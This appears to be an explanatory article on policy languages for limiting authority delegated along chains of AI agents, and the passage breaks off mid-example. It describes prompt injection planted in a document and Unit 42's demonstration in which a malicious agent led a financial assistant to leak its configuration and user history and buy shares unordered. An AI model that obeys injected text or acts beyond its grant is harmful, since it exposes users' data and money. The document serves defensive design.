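# Formal policy languages for delegation and privilege control across chains of AI agents

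## What goes wrong when AI agents pass authority to one another?

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works towards a goal over many steps, using other software along the way. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and starts again. The agent acts through tool calls, in which the model produces a structured request, for instance to read a file or pay an invoice, and conventional software carries it out.

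An agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, which can hand part of that to a third. The second agent usually needs some of the first agent's permissions, such as access to a file, to do its part. Delegation therefore transfers authority as well as data, and *DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposal for controlling delegation, points out that the authority is less visible. A formal policy language for delegation is a notation for stating limits on these transfers precisely enough for software to check them.

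### The vocabulary of access control

A principal is anyone or anything that can hold permissions: a person, an agent or a service. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, and authorization determines whether the request is allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, notes that an agent may hold valid credentials and still lack authority for a specific request. The usual credential is an access token, a piece of data that a service accepts as proof of permission.

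The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the checking between two components. The decision point evaluates each request against the policy, and the enforcement point allows or blocks the request according to the result. Much of the thinking behind this is decades old. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user operates with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. It also called for complete mediation, a check on every access to every object.

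A system can record permissions with the resource or with the holder. An access control list is kept with the resource and names the principals who may use it, so the enforcement point looks up whoever is asking. A capability is an unforgeable credential, kept by the holder, that both names a resource and grants a right to use it, so the enforcement point only has to examine the credential. To pass on access under a list, someone with the right to edit the list must add a name, whereas the holder of a capability can hand it over. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in a formal model that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different.

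Finally, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for trading one token for another, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. When A impersonates B, a service cannot tell A from B within the rights that the token covers. When A acts under delegation, it keeps its own identity and acts openly as B's representative.

### Ana's delegation

Ana works in finance and wants a report on the third quarter. She gives the job to an agent called Planner. Until 14:00, Planner may read the files in /finance/q3 and spend up to $500 on things such as market data. Ana also allows at most two further hops, where a hop is one delegation from one principal to the next. Planner passes the research to a second agent, Researcher, with access to the same folder and a $200 spending limit. Researcher then asks a third agent, Reader, to summarise one document.

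| Hop | Files | Spending limit | Expires | Further hops allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to Planner | everything in /finance/q3 | $500 | 14:00 | 2 |
| Planner to Researcher | everything in /finance/q3 | $200 | 14:00 | 1 |
| Researcher to Reader | only summary.pdf in that folder | nothing | 13:00 | 0 |

The three hops form a delegation chain. The folder, amounts and times are constraints, meaning conditions on a permission. Planner set no new expiry time, so Ana's 14:00 expiry also applies to Researcher. Each row grants no more authority than the row above it, a property called attenuation.

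### A forwarded token

Planner holds an access token that matches the first row. Planner can get Researcher working most quickly by copying that token into the task message, and Researcher can do the same for Reader. When Reader presents the token to the file store, the enforcement point confirms that it is genuine, unexpired and valid for the whole folder, and allows the request. The second and third rows now exist only as text in messages between agents. Reader can open every file in /finance/q3 and spend $500, and its access lasts an hour longer than it should.

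Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on the identity of AI agents, such tokens carry no proof that the presenter is the rightful holder, and people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, lists token theft and over-broad sub-agents as separate threats. Forwarding the whole token aggravates both, because each copy is another that can leak, and an attacker who takes over Reader gains everything in the first row.

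The records also show every payment under Planner's name, so Ana's delegation has become impersonation. If $300 goes on something she never wanted, she cannot tell which agent spent it. Her limit of two further hops has no effect either, because a copied token doesn't record how many agents it has passed through. It is worse when people give agents their own personal and workplace credentials, which NIST describes as a common pattern, because then even the first row disappears.

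### Instructions inside a document

Now suppose that every agent holds exactly the permission in its row, but someone has planted a sentence in summary.pdf telling whatever system reads it to fetch the payroll data. This is prompt injection, in which text supplied as material to process works as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to how language models operate. Unlike a database engine, which can keep instructions separate from data, a language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between the developer's request and a stranger's text. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

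The outcome depends on Reader's permissions. If the third row is in force, Reader may well request the payroll file, but the enforcement point refuses because the permission covers only one PDF. If Reader has a copy of Planner's token, the payroll request still fails because payroll is outside /finance/q3, but a differently worded injection could reach the rest of the folder and the $500. If Reader runs under Ana's own login, and Ana is allowed to see salaries, the salary data leaks. The model behaves equally badly in all three cases and only the permission changes the damage, which is why David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model over attempts to filter out malicious text.

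Narrow permissions still leave a gap, because agents return text up the chain to agents with more authority. When Reader returns a summary to Researcher, the summary can contain the planted sentence, and Researcher has $200 to spend. A purchase of $150 would then pass every check. For this reason, Surapani and colleagues keep two separate graphs, one recording who gave authority to whom and the other recording where each piece of content came from. They argue that a decision about a tool call needs both. A language that covers only the first graph can cap Ana's loss at $200 in this case, but it can't rule out a loss.

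### The confused deputy

In the remaining failure, some other service, rather than an agent, holds too much authority and uses it on behalf of a caller who lacks it. This failure is called the confused deputy, after Hardy's short 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

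Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. Checking the file name would not have helped much, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. His colleagues added a system call for switching between the two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. The compiler would use its own capability to write to the statistics file and one supplied by the user to write to the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file could not supply one to the compiler.

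In Ana's company, the deputy might be a reporting service that can access all payroll records because it prepares reports for many departments. Reader asks it for the quarter's salaries. The service recognises Reader as a legitimate internal caller, queries the payroll database under its own rights and returns the figures. The database checks the request against the service's permissions rather than Reader's.

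*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the condition in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. An agent that accesses a target becomes a confused deputy when

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who started the task. For one user and one agent this works well. A longer chain breaks it. If Ana is senior enough to read payroll, the pair (Ana, payroll) belongs to R, and by this definition there is no confused deputy. Yet Ana never gave payroll access to Planner, let alone to Reader. The reporting service would have to compare the request with what actually came down the chain, and Ana's own rights are the wrong yardstick. Surapani and colleagues put the needed question as "whose authority is exercised, for what task, through which delegation chain".

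Recent writers often extend the term "confused deputy" to cover prompt injection. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and says that, unlike the classical kind, it cannot be fixed. Hardy's remedy, capabilities, worked because a programmer had specified in the compiler's code which capability went with which file. An agent with two capabilities instead chooses between them based on the text it has just processed, some of which an attacker may have written. Capabilities still limit what the agent can reach, but they do not guarantee that it uses the right one.

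### A demonstration with two agents

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in a working system that one agent can exploit another's authority. Its researchers built two agents, a financial assistant that served a user and a malicious research assistant. The agents communicated through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for exchanging tasks between agents from different makers. When the user asked for market news, the financial assistant delegated the request to the research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant used the open session to send the financial assistant further instructions, a technique the researchers call agent session smuggling. In one scenario, the financial assistant disclosed its configuration and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, it bought 10 shares that the user had not ordered. An ordinary chat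 window would have shown the user only the news summary.

Unit 42's demonstration shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. Unit 42 had not observed the attack in real use, and the share purchase assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had. Unit 42 also stresses that it found no defect in A2A itself. The attack worked because one agent trusted its partner by default, and any protocol that retains a conversation over several turns would be open to the same abuse.

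Later accounts have confused where the authority came from. In *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, Kolhe (2026) writes that the research assistant inherited access to the share-buying tool, and recommends credentials that narrow at each hop. In Unit 42's log, however, the financial assistant called its own tool. Narrowing the research assistant's permissions could not have prevented the purchase, because the research assistant never needed permission to buy anything.

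In Ana's chain, the equivalent would be a reply from Reader that causes Planner to spend Planner's money, and only the first row would matter. David C passes on the rule that a model's privileges drop to those of a party while it processes information from that party. Applied strictly, this would be safe, but Planner could not spend anything once Reader's reply was part of its working text, which would leave it unable to do much of its job. Unit 42 instead puts human confirmation first, but only for sensitive actions and through a channel that the model cannot influence.

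### Permissions for a plan that does not exist yet

These kinds of failure predate AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "propagation" for a principal receiving access and then authorizing another, and they warned that permission changes requested by running programs introduce much of the complexity. Agents add uncertainty about what the program will do. Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that in a conventional distributed system, the code fixes which component calls which. A developer can read the code, list the resources it needs and grant access to those. An agent workflow instead composes its sequence of actions as it runs, from text that mixes instructions with whatever the agent has found so far.

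When Ana sets her limits, nobody knows that summary.pdf will be the file that matters, because Researcher finds it only after looking through the folder. Nobody has chosen the tools yet either, and there are many to choose from. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The choice of tool can affect which permissions the task requires. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that can process records locally or send them to a hosted service. Both routes may produce the same report, but the second discloses the records to another party, and permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to transmit it.

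Reid and colleagues describe some agents as already dealing with unknown counterparties on the open internet, beyond the reach of the deploying organisation's controls. Longer chains also make small errors harder to catch. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of a "zone of indifference" from the study of human organisations, meaning the range of orders a subordinate carries out without question. Current models comply with nearly anything that does not trigger a hard safety rule, so if Planner slightly misreads Ana's purpose, Researcher and Reader can act on the error without challenging it. A delegated agent can also keep working after the agent above it has changed the plan.

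Ana could avoid the uncertainty by granting broad access at the start, but NIST warns that agents with such access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting whole datasets. She could also approve each step herself, but people who get many such requests learn to click "allow" without reading them, so their approval protects very little. Ana therefore has to state her limits before the plan exists, in terms general enough to cover files and agents she has never heard of and exact enough for a payment service to refuse Reader without asking her.

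## What must a policy language for delegation be able to say?

A policy language is formal when it has a syntax, a semantics and a decision procedure. The syntax fixes which expressions count as rules. The semantics gives each rule an exact meaning, usually the set of requests it allows. The decision procedure takes a rule and a request and always finishes with an answer. If Ana just told Planner to stick to third-quarter material and keep the spending reasonable, Planner could act on that instruction. But a payment service could not compute whether $180 is reasonable, and two careful auditors could disagree about what the instruction allows.

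Scope names improve only slightly on prose. OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens, expresses permissions as short labels such as files.read. A program can check whether a token contains a label, but each service defines what the label covers, so the program cannot determine from the names alone whether finance.view is narrower than files.read. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that scopes only record what a user approved, while the server that holds the resource still decides whether to allow access.

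Software can test rules written in a formal language before anyone relies on them, in ways it could not test Ana's sentence. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) cites Cedar, Amazon's authorization language, as evidence that a language can be fast in practice and still precise enough for a program to test whether two policies are equivalent. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a language with separate blocks for grants, forbidden combinations and delegation. Its analyser found permissions that no agent could obtain because their conditions were inconsistent.

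However, machine-readable rules do not automatically cover delegation. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) presents OAP, a specification for checking an agent's tool calls against declarative rules, and acknowledges that version 1.0 has no delegation model. OAP could express Researcher's limits, but it has no standard way to express that they derive from Planner's.

### Eleven requirements

To express everything in Ana's example, and the changes she might reasonably want to make to it, a language has to meet eleven requirements.

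1. A rule can test every principal in the chain. The file store should refuse Reader if Planner or Researcher had no access to summary.pdf, even if Reader's own credential is genuine.
2. Each hop passes on equal or narrower authority. Planner can give Researcher $200 of its $500 but not $600.
3. The right to delegate is separate from the right to use. Ana can let Planner spend money and still forbid it to hand any spending on.
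4. A rule can limit the number of further hops. Reader has none left, so it cannot bring in a fourth agent.
5. A rule can depend on time and circumstances. Planner's access ends at 14:00, and Ana might also confine it to the company network.
6. A rule can require approval from several parties. A purchase above $400 might need two of the three finance managers.
7. A rule can depend on what has already happened in the run. Once Researcher has read the finance folder, it may no longer send messages outside the company.
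8. An answer can be something other than yes or no. The payment service might ask Ana about a $150 purchase instead of refusing it.
9. A principal can withdraw a permission early, and the withdrawal reaches everyone further down. If Ana stops the job at noon, Researcher and Reader lose their access too.
10. Every decision leaves a record of the chain and the rule applied. Ana can then find out which agent spent the $300.
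11. A rule means the same thing in every organisation that applies it. If Reader belongs to an outside firm, "read" must not include keeping a copy there when it excludes that in Ana's company.

Support for such a list is still limited. Surapani and colleagues find that proposals converge on preserving the delegation chain, narrowing authority at each hop, binding authority to a task and producing audit evidence, but they call this an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) reports preliminary evidence from a production platform that ordinary operation causes the kinds of authorization failures these requirements address, even without an attacker.

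The argument for separating delegation from use is that an agent may do a task well and still be a poor judge of whether another agent can be trusted with it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions an agent may grant to others, and an outside verifier for agents that lack this judgement. *DelegateGuard* uses a simpler scheme, in which grants list "delegate" as an operation alongside read, transform and transmit. Each child grant must have a smaller depth number than its parent, so every chain eventually stops. Since "delegate" applies to a whole grant, Ana would probably need two grants to let Planner pass on access to the files but not the money.

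Attenuation must also cover conditions as well as permitted actions. When an agent delegates, it may not add permitted actions or remove conditions. *Mandato* (2026), a system of digitally signed mandates for agents, enforces both rules and also prevents an action that needs confirmation from becoming automatic further down the chain. If Ana has to confirm Planner's purchases, Planner cannot give Researcher the same spending right without the same confirmation requirement.

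Even the simplest limit in Ana's table depends on history. If Researcher has already spent $150 of its $200, a payment service must reject a request for $60, so it needs a record of earlier spending. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a record of earlier actions passes along the chain with a budget of six ceilings: delegation depth, the cumulative reach of possible damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and computing cost. The ceilings can only fall from hop to hop, and the infrastructure keeps the count so that no agent can negotiate its own limit.

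*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) allows for answers between yes and no by defining a delegation envelope, the set of actions that satisfy all the applicable conditions. An agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. For conditions that depend on interpreting ordinary language, the paper has a probabilistic version that requires a higher probability of compliance for more serious actions. A $5 purchase could then go ahead on weaker evidence than a $450 one. The threshold is formal, but the probability may come from a model's judgement, in which case the rule is only as reliable as that estimate.

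A shared meaning matters even within one company, because a delegation chain crosses many interfaces. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a policy that allows disclosure only to an approved recipient. The policy has to keep constraining the delegated agents and the tools through which they release information. If a tool translates the policy into permission to send to anyone, the restriction on recipients is lost.

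### Two published lists

Ibrahim and Li of Huawei set six requirements. Under RQ1, agents have their own identities and act only under a user's delegation. RQ2 treats delegation as a contract that states who may act for whom, under what constraints and for what purpose. RQ3 builds delegation and scope into the access rules, so that every action is checked against the agent's identity and the authority it has inherited at that moment. RQ4 requires a traceable record, because Ibrahim and Li consider it impractical to prevent all misuse. RQ5 makes decisions depend on context, such as network location or time of request. RQ6 requires reuse of an organisation's existing access rules, since nobody can list every action an agent might take.

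Under RQ2 they distinguish six types of delegation, some of which can be combined.

| Type | Meaning | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The agent acts for the delegator without constraints | Planner may do anything Ana may do |
| Scoped | The agent gets a subset of the delegator's actions or resources | Only /finance/q3 |
| Conditional | The authority holds only while a condition is met | Only on the company network |
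| Depth-bounded | The authority can travel at most K further hops; K = 0 forbids onward delegation | K = 2 for Planner |
| Temporal | A conditional delegation whose condition is a time | Until 14:00 |
| Group | Several principals must authorize the delegation, for example n out of m | Two of three finance managers |

Full delegation seems to conflict with RQ1, because Ibrahim and Li equate it with classical impersonation and RQ1 rules out agents that impersonate users. Letting the agent hold all of Ana's rights under its own name could reconcile the two. Her records would then be accurate, but she would be as exposed as if she had handed over her password.

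The other list comes from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026). In this design, one component, the reasoning plane, makes each decision, and four others carry it out in the network, the identity system, the device and the data store. Section 8.4 derives five requirements for the policy language:

- Rules must be able to refer to the chain as a whole, as in "every principal in the chain holds this capability".
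- A rule must be able to remove a capability for the remainder of a session.
- The language must offer six outcomes besides plain permission and refusal.
- Rules must be able to refer to earlier events in the session.
- One decision must yield instructions for each of the four enforcing components.

The six outcomes are pause, escalate to a person or other authority, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the proposed action, defer it until some check succeeds, and roll back what has already happened. Rollback is the hardest to implement, and Tallam acknowledges that some effects, such as a sent email, cannot be undone.

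According to section 8.4, current languages do not meet these requirements without extension, although Cedar and Rego, the language of the policy engine Open Policy Agent, each cover part of them. The section asserts this without testing either language against each requirement, and it proposes no language. *From Intent to Execution Grant* is more optimistic about existing tools and holds that an implementation could compile its own policies to Cedar or Rego. Tallam's practical advice narrows the disagreement, because it keeps an existing evaluator for individual requests and adds a layer around it for history and richer answers. But part of the policy's meaning is then in the outer layer's code, which an analyser for Cedar would not examine.

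Both lists require attenuation. Ibrahim and Li leave the policy designer to define which scopes are narrower than others, while Tallam builds attenuation into the definition of a principal, so a rule that grants a child more than its parent has is malformed and is never evaluated. Tallam's approach is safer because no combination of well-formed rules can widen authority. But his subset condition is incomplete as written. If the parent's only listed permission is to read a folder, permission to read summary.pdf in that folder is not literally a member of the parent's set. A checker must therefore compare what the two permissions allow, and neither list gives a method for doing so.

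They also disagree about whether a delegation survives when the delegator later loses access. Suppose Ana moves to another department at 11:00 and loses her access to /finance/q3. Ibrahim and Li evaluate the chain against everyone's current permissions, so Researcher's next request fails. Tallam's definition uses the rights each principal held when it delegated and ignores later losses, so Researcher could carry on until 14:00 unless something else intervened. Short expiry times, which Tallam favours to limit how long an attacker can exploit a compromised agent, would also shorten this gap. Ana's employer would almost certainly prefer the live check, but that check requires current records at every decision, and a file store in another company may not have access to them.

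Ibrahim and Li separate the right to delegate from the right to use only through the depth limit. An agent with K = 0 can use its authority but cannot delegate it. Tallam's five requirements do not separate the two rights. Neither list includes a common meaning across organisations, and RQ6 works against one, because reusing a company's existing rules saves work but also preserves whatever that company means by "view" or "edit". This causes little trouble in the central trust domain that Ibrahim and Li assume all the agents can reach, but it becomes a problem once the chain leaves the company.

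### What a checker can prove

The more a language can express, the less a checker may be able to prove about its rules. Deciding a single request is usually manageable. But before she starts the job, Ana may want to know whether any sequence of agent actions could give Reader payroll access. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that such questions are undecidable for a general model of access control, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case.

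Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell holds the subject's rights over that object. Commands change the table. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if so, carries out a fixed series of steps, which can add or delete a right or create or destroy a subject or object. A typical command is

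if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file).

A right leaks when a command enters it into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Checking whether one command leaks a right from one table is easy. Checking safety is hard because there is no limit on the length of the sequences or the number of new subjects they can create.

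Harrison and colleagues' proof shows that a protection system can simulate any Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A line of subjects represents the tape, with each subject owning the next. The rights a subject holds over itself record the symbol in its cell, and one subject also holds a right that stands for the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and creating a subject lengthens the tape. One particular right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can decide safety for every protection system. There is even a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety from every starting table.

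The theorem still holds, but Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected errors in two of the original paper's other arguments. They also questioned its definition of a leak, which counts a right as leaked even if the same cell held it at the start and lost it in between. The more natural question is whether a particular subject that lacks a particular right over a particular object at the start can ever gain it, and they proved that this is undecidable too. Ana's question about Reader and payroll has this form.

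The theorem still allows a proof that one particular system is safe, or an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. If every command consists of one step, safety is decidable, but such a system cannot create a file and record its owner in the same command. If no command can create anything, safety is decidable but probably takes exponential time in the worst case. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, safety remains undecidable in the monotonic case, in which nothing is ever deleted, so giving up revocation would not help. By contrast, O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a security textbook, records that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 whose security is decidable in time proportional to its size.

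Attenuation is a restriction that makes delegation easier to check. In the general model, a command can enter a right into a cell even if the subject issuing the command does not hold that right. Under attenuation, a new agent starts with no more rights than its delegator had, so a right missing from Ana's grant cannot appear anywhere below her, however many agents Planner creates. A checker can therefore rule out payroll access through delegation by reading only the first row of her table. Tallam makes the same point using a lattice, an ordering of permission sets in which every hop moves down or stays level, though the paper argues for its invariants informally rather than proving them. The guarantee covers only authority that comes through the chain, so an agent could still reach payroll through the reporting service, which queries it under its own rights.

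Attenuation alone does not determine which agents will receive a right that Ana granted. That depends on the rules for passing the right on. Rules that depend on history or on other principals' rights reintroduce the kind of test that Harrison and colleagues used to build their machine. A depth limit does not cap the number of agents, because Planner can create any number of Researchers at the same depth. To know in advance which agents will receive the right, a designer may have to cap the number of agents or restrict the conditions those rules can test.

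Existing agent languages make this trade-off differently. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) claims that MAPL, its policy language, can express any decidable condition on the arguments of a call. A decision point can evaluate each such condition, but no general procedure can tell whether one arbitrary condition is at least as strict as another, which an attenuation check has to establish. OAP's simpler rules are easier to write and audit, but *Before the Tool Call* acknowledges that a rule combining a manager's approval, a matching jurisdiction and a 30-day average needs several policies or an extended language. The simpler language is the better starting point for delegation, because a limit cannot safely pass from one agent to the next if nobody can compare it with the parent limit.

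### The requirements as a yardstick

Neither of the two published lists fully covers more than half of the eleven requirements.

| Requirement | Ibrahim and Li | Tallam, section 8.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conditions on the whole chain | Partly: the chain must start with an authorized user | Yes |
| 2. Attenuation | Yes, with the ordering left to each domain | Yes, but no method for comparing constraints |
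| 3. Separate right to delegate | Partly: a depth limit of 0 allows use but forbids onward delegation | No |
| 4. Depth limits | Yes | No |
| 5. Time and context | Yes | Not listed; expiry is part of each capability |
| 6. Several approvals | Yes | No; escalation goes to one authority |
| 7. Conditions on history | No | Yes |
| 8. Answers beyond yes and no | No | Yes |
| 9. Revocation | Not listed; follows from live checks | Partly: removal for the rest of a session |
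| 10. Audit record | Yes | Left to the surrounding architecture |
| 11. Same meaning across organisations | No | No |

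## How can a verifier tell that one permission is no wider than another?

A person can see at once that permission to open summary.pdf is narrower than permission to open everything in /finance/q3. A file store that has never dealt with Reader or Researcher must determine this from the text of the two rules. To do so, it needs a subsumption check, which tests whether a parent permission allows everything its child allows.

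*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) sets out such a procedure in detail. It is an Internet-Draft, a working proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and it has no official standing yet. Niyikiza published one version in March 2026 and a second, with fewer constraint types, in June. In both, a token lists the tools an agent may call and the constraints on each tool's arguments, the values passed in a call, such as a file path or an amount.

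### Permissions as sets of calls

Let C(T) be the set of tool calls that token T allows, where a call consists of a tool's name and its arguments. A child token passes the check when

C(child) ⊆ C(parent),

meaning that every call in the child's set is also in the parent's. Reader's set contains a single call, which opens /finance/q3/summary.pdf. Researcher's set contains that call, a similar one for every other file in the folder, and payments of up to $200.

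The "no wider than" relation is a partial order. It is transitive, so if Reader's set lies within Researcher's and Researcher's lies within Planner's, then Reader's lies within Planner's. A verifier therefore only has to compare neighbours in the chain. The order is partial because some permissions are not comparable. For example, neither permission to read one file nor permission to spend $10 contains the other, so an agent that holds only one cannot derive the other.

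Any two permissions also have a meet, the largest permission that lies within both. For sets of calls, the meet is the intersection. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a September draft with much the same aim, defines a child's authority as the meet of the parent's authority and the child's request. If Researcher asks for $600 and all of /finance, and Planner has $500 and /finance/q3, Researcher gets $500 and /finance/q3. No request can give Researcher more than Planner has. But a verifier can't assume that Planner calculated the meet honestly, so Asor's verification algorithm compares the child's authority with the parent's at every hop.

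The verifier has to compare the permissions' rules, because it can't list every call each one allows when the possible file names and message texts are unlimited. It must establish that every argument value that satisfies the child's constraint also satisfies the parent's. For spending limits, comparing the two limits is enough. If the child's limit is 200 and the parent's is 500, any amount the child allows is also allowed by the parent.

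C(T) describes single calls, and Niyikiza acknowledges that the tokens do not limit how often an agent makes an allowed call. Enforcing Ana's $500 total therefore still requires a record of earlier payments.

### Nine basic types of constraint

Nine constraint types appear in both versions of Niyikiza's draft. In each example below, the parent's constraint comes before the arrow, and the child's constraint on the same argument comes after it.

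| Type | The child is narrower if | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | it has the same value | summary.pdf → summary.pdf | summary.pdf → notes.pdf |
| Range | its bounds are at least as tight | at most 500 → at most 200 | at most 500 → at most 600, or no maximum |
| Allowed set | all its values are in the parent's set | q3.pdf or q4.pdf → q3.pdf | q3.pdf → q3.pdf or payroll.xlsx |
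| Excluded set | it excludes everything the parent excludes | not payroll.xlsx → neither payroll.xlsx nor bonuses.xlsx | neither payroll.xlsx nor bonuses.xlsx → not payroll.xlsx |
| Required list items | it requires everything the parent requires | must include Ana → must include Ana and Ben | must include Ana and Ben → must include Ana |
| Allowed list items | it allows no item the parent forbids | only Ana and Ben → only Ana | only Ana → only Ana and Ben |
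| Wildcard | the parent is also a wildcard | anything → anything | at most 200 → anything |
| All of several clauses | it keeps or tightens every parent clause | at most 500 → at most 200 and at least 10 | at most 500 and at least 10 → at most 500 |
| Any of several clauses | each of its clauses lies within one parent clause | pdf, csv or xlsx → pdf or csv | pdf, csv or xlsx → pdf or docx |

The rules also allow some changes of constraint type. An exact value of 150 is narrower than a range up to 200, and any constraint is narrower than a wildcard. A verifier must reject every pair of types that the draft does not list. Inside an "all" constraint, the March version matched only clauses of the same type, so "exactly 150" could not replace "at most 200". The June version allows this replacement. For expiry times and hop limits, the verifier only needs to compare two numbers.

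Programmers can misimplement even simple rules. Both versions state that a range's bound may only become stricter about whether it includes its endpoint, and illustrate this with two bounds of equal value. Suppose Planner has "less than $200" and gives Researcher "at most $150". One programmer might accept this because 150 is below 200, and another might reject it because the child's bound includes its endpoint. Confusing the order of inputs is more dangerous. The comparison function takes the parent first in the draft's section on extensions, but takes the child first in its pseudocode for "all". A programmer who reversed them would accept wider child permissions and reject narrower ones.

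### Arguments that nobody mentioned

Suppose the tool that reads files also has an optional argument, copy_to, which sends a copy to another address. If Ana constrains only the path, an agent could read a permitted file and send it anywhere. Niyikiza's closed-world rule prevents this. If a tool has any constraints, the enforcement point rejects every call that includes an argument without a constraint or omits an argument that has one. To allow any value for an argument, the issuer must give it a wildcard. A tool listed with no constraints accepts any arguments.

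Under this rule, if the parent constrains any argument of a tool, the child must constrain exactly the same arguments. Constraining an additional argument does not narrow the permission. If Planner's token constrains only amount and payee, and Researcher's also constrains memo, then every call Researcher can make includes a memo and no call Planner can make does, so the two sets of calls don't overlap. Dropping payee fails for the same reason. If the parent has no constraints for the tool, the child may add any, because the parent already permits every call to that tool.

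The drawback is that once a tool has a limit on one argument, none of its arguments can be optional. If the payment tool has a limit on amount, for example, the policy must either require a memo, by giving it a wildcard, or forbid one. Niyikiza's June version leaves optional constrained arguments to extensions and to separate profiles of the standard.

In Asor, by contrast, anything without a constraint is unlimited. A child may therefore add a constraint on a new quantity, which narrows its authority, but may never drop one that the parent has. This rule makes policies easier to extend, since Planner can restrict payees even if Ana never mentioned them, but it also leaves copy_to unrestricted until someone adds a constraint on it. The closed-world rule is the safer default for agents that choose their tools as they run, because nobody can foresee every argument those tools might take.

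### A smaller vocabulary

Asor's tokens express permitted operations as dotted names such as `crm.read`, which the draft calls scopes. A parent's `crm.*` covers any name that begins with `crm.`, so it covers `crm.x.y.z` but not `crmx.read`. A wildcard can appear only at the end, after a dot, and a verifier rejects forms such as `crm.re*` as malformed before comparing scopes. The verifier can then check whether one scope covers another with a single text comparison.

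Six types of constraint supplement the scopes: maximum, minimum, allowed set, excluded set, prefix and rank. Rank is for values with an agreed order, such as network access in Asor's example, which runs from "none" through "internal" to "any". A parent with "internal" access can pass on "none" but not "any". The vocabulary has no "and", "or" or "not" for combining constraints, which removes some of the hardest comparisons. If a token contains several constraints, all of them apply.

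Asor gives a formula for comparing maximum, minimum, allowed set and rank constraints. Excluded sets and prefixes fall under a general rule that the child's permitted values must be a subset of the parent's. It follows that adding to the parent's exclusion list or extending its prefix narrows the permission. The comparison is less clear when the constraint type changes. If Planner's constraint is the prefix `/finance/q3/` and Reader's is a set containing only `/finance/q3/summary.pdf`, Reader's is narrower in meaning. But Asor's draft requires a "corresponding" constraint in the child without defining whether it must be of the same type, so two verifiers could disagree about Reader's token. Niyikiza's draft includes a list of permitted pairs to avoid such disagreements.

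The prefix type also has a weakness with file paths. In a path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so `/finance/q3/../payroll/salaries.xlsx` leads to the payroll folder even though it begins with `/finance/q3/`. Asor's definition only requires the value to begin with the prefix, so the enforcement point must resolve the dots before comparing the two, or the constraint will allow access to the salaries file.

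### When more text means more authority

Niyikiza's March version had four further types: patterns, regular expressions, negation and conditions written in the Common Expression Language (CEL). These can express much more, but a rule that uses them can easily look narrower than another and turn out to be wider.

CEL is a small language for conditions that come out true or false. It writes "and" as `&&` and "or" as `||`, and it groups `&&` first, much as arithmetic does multiplication before addition. Say Planner's condition on a payment is

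`amount <= 500`

and Planner writes this condition for Researcher:

`(amount <= 500) && amount > 10 || amount == 9000`

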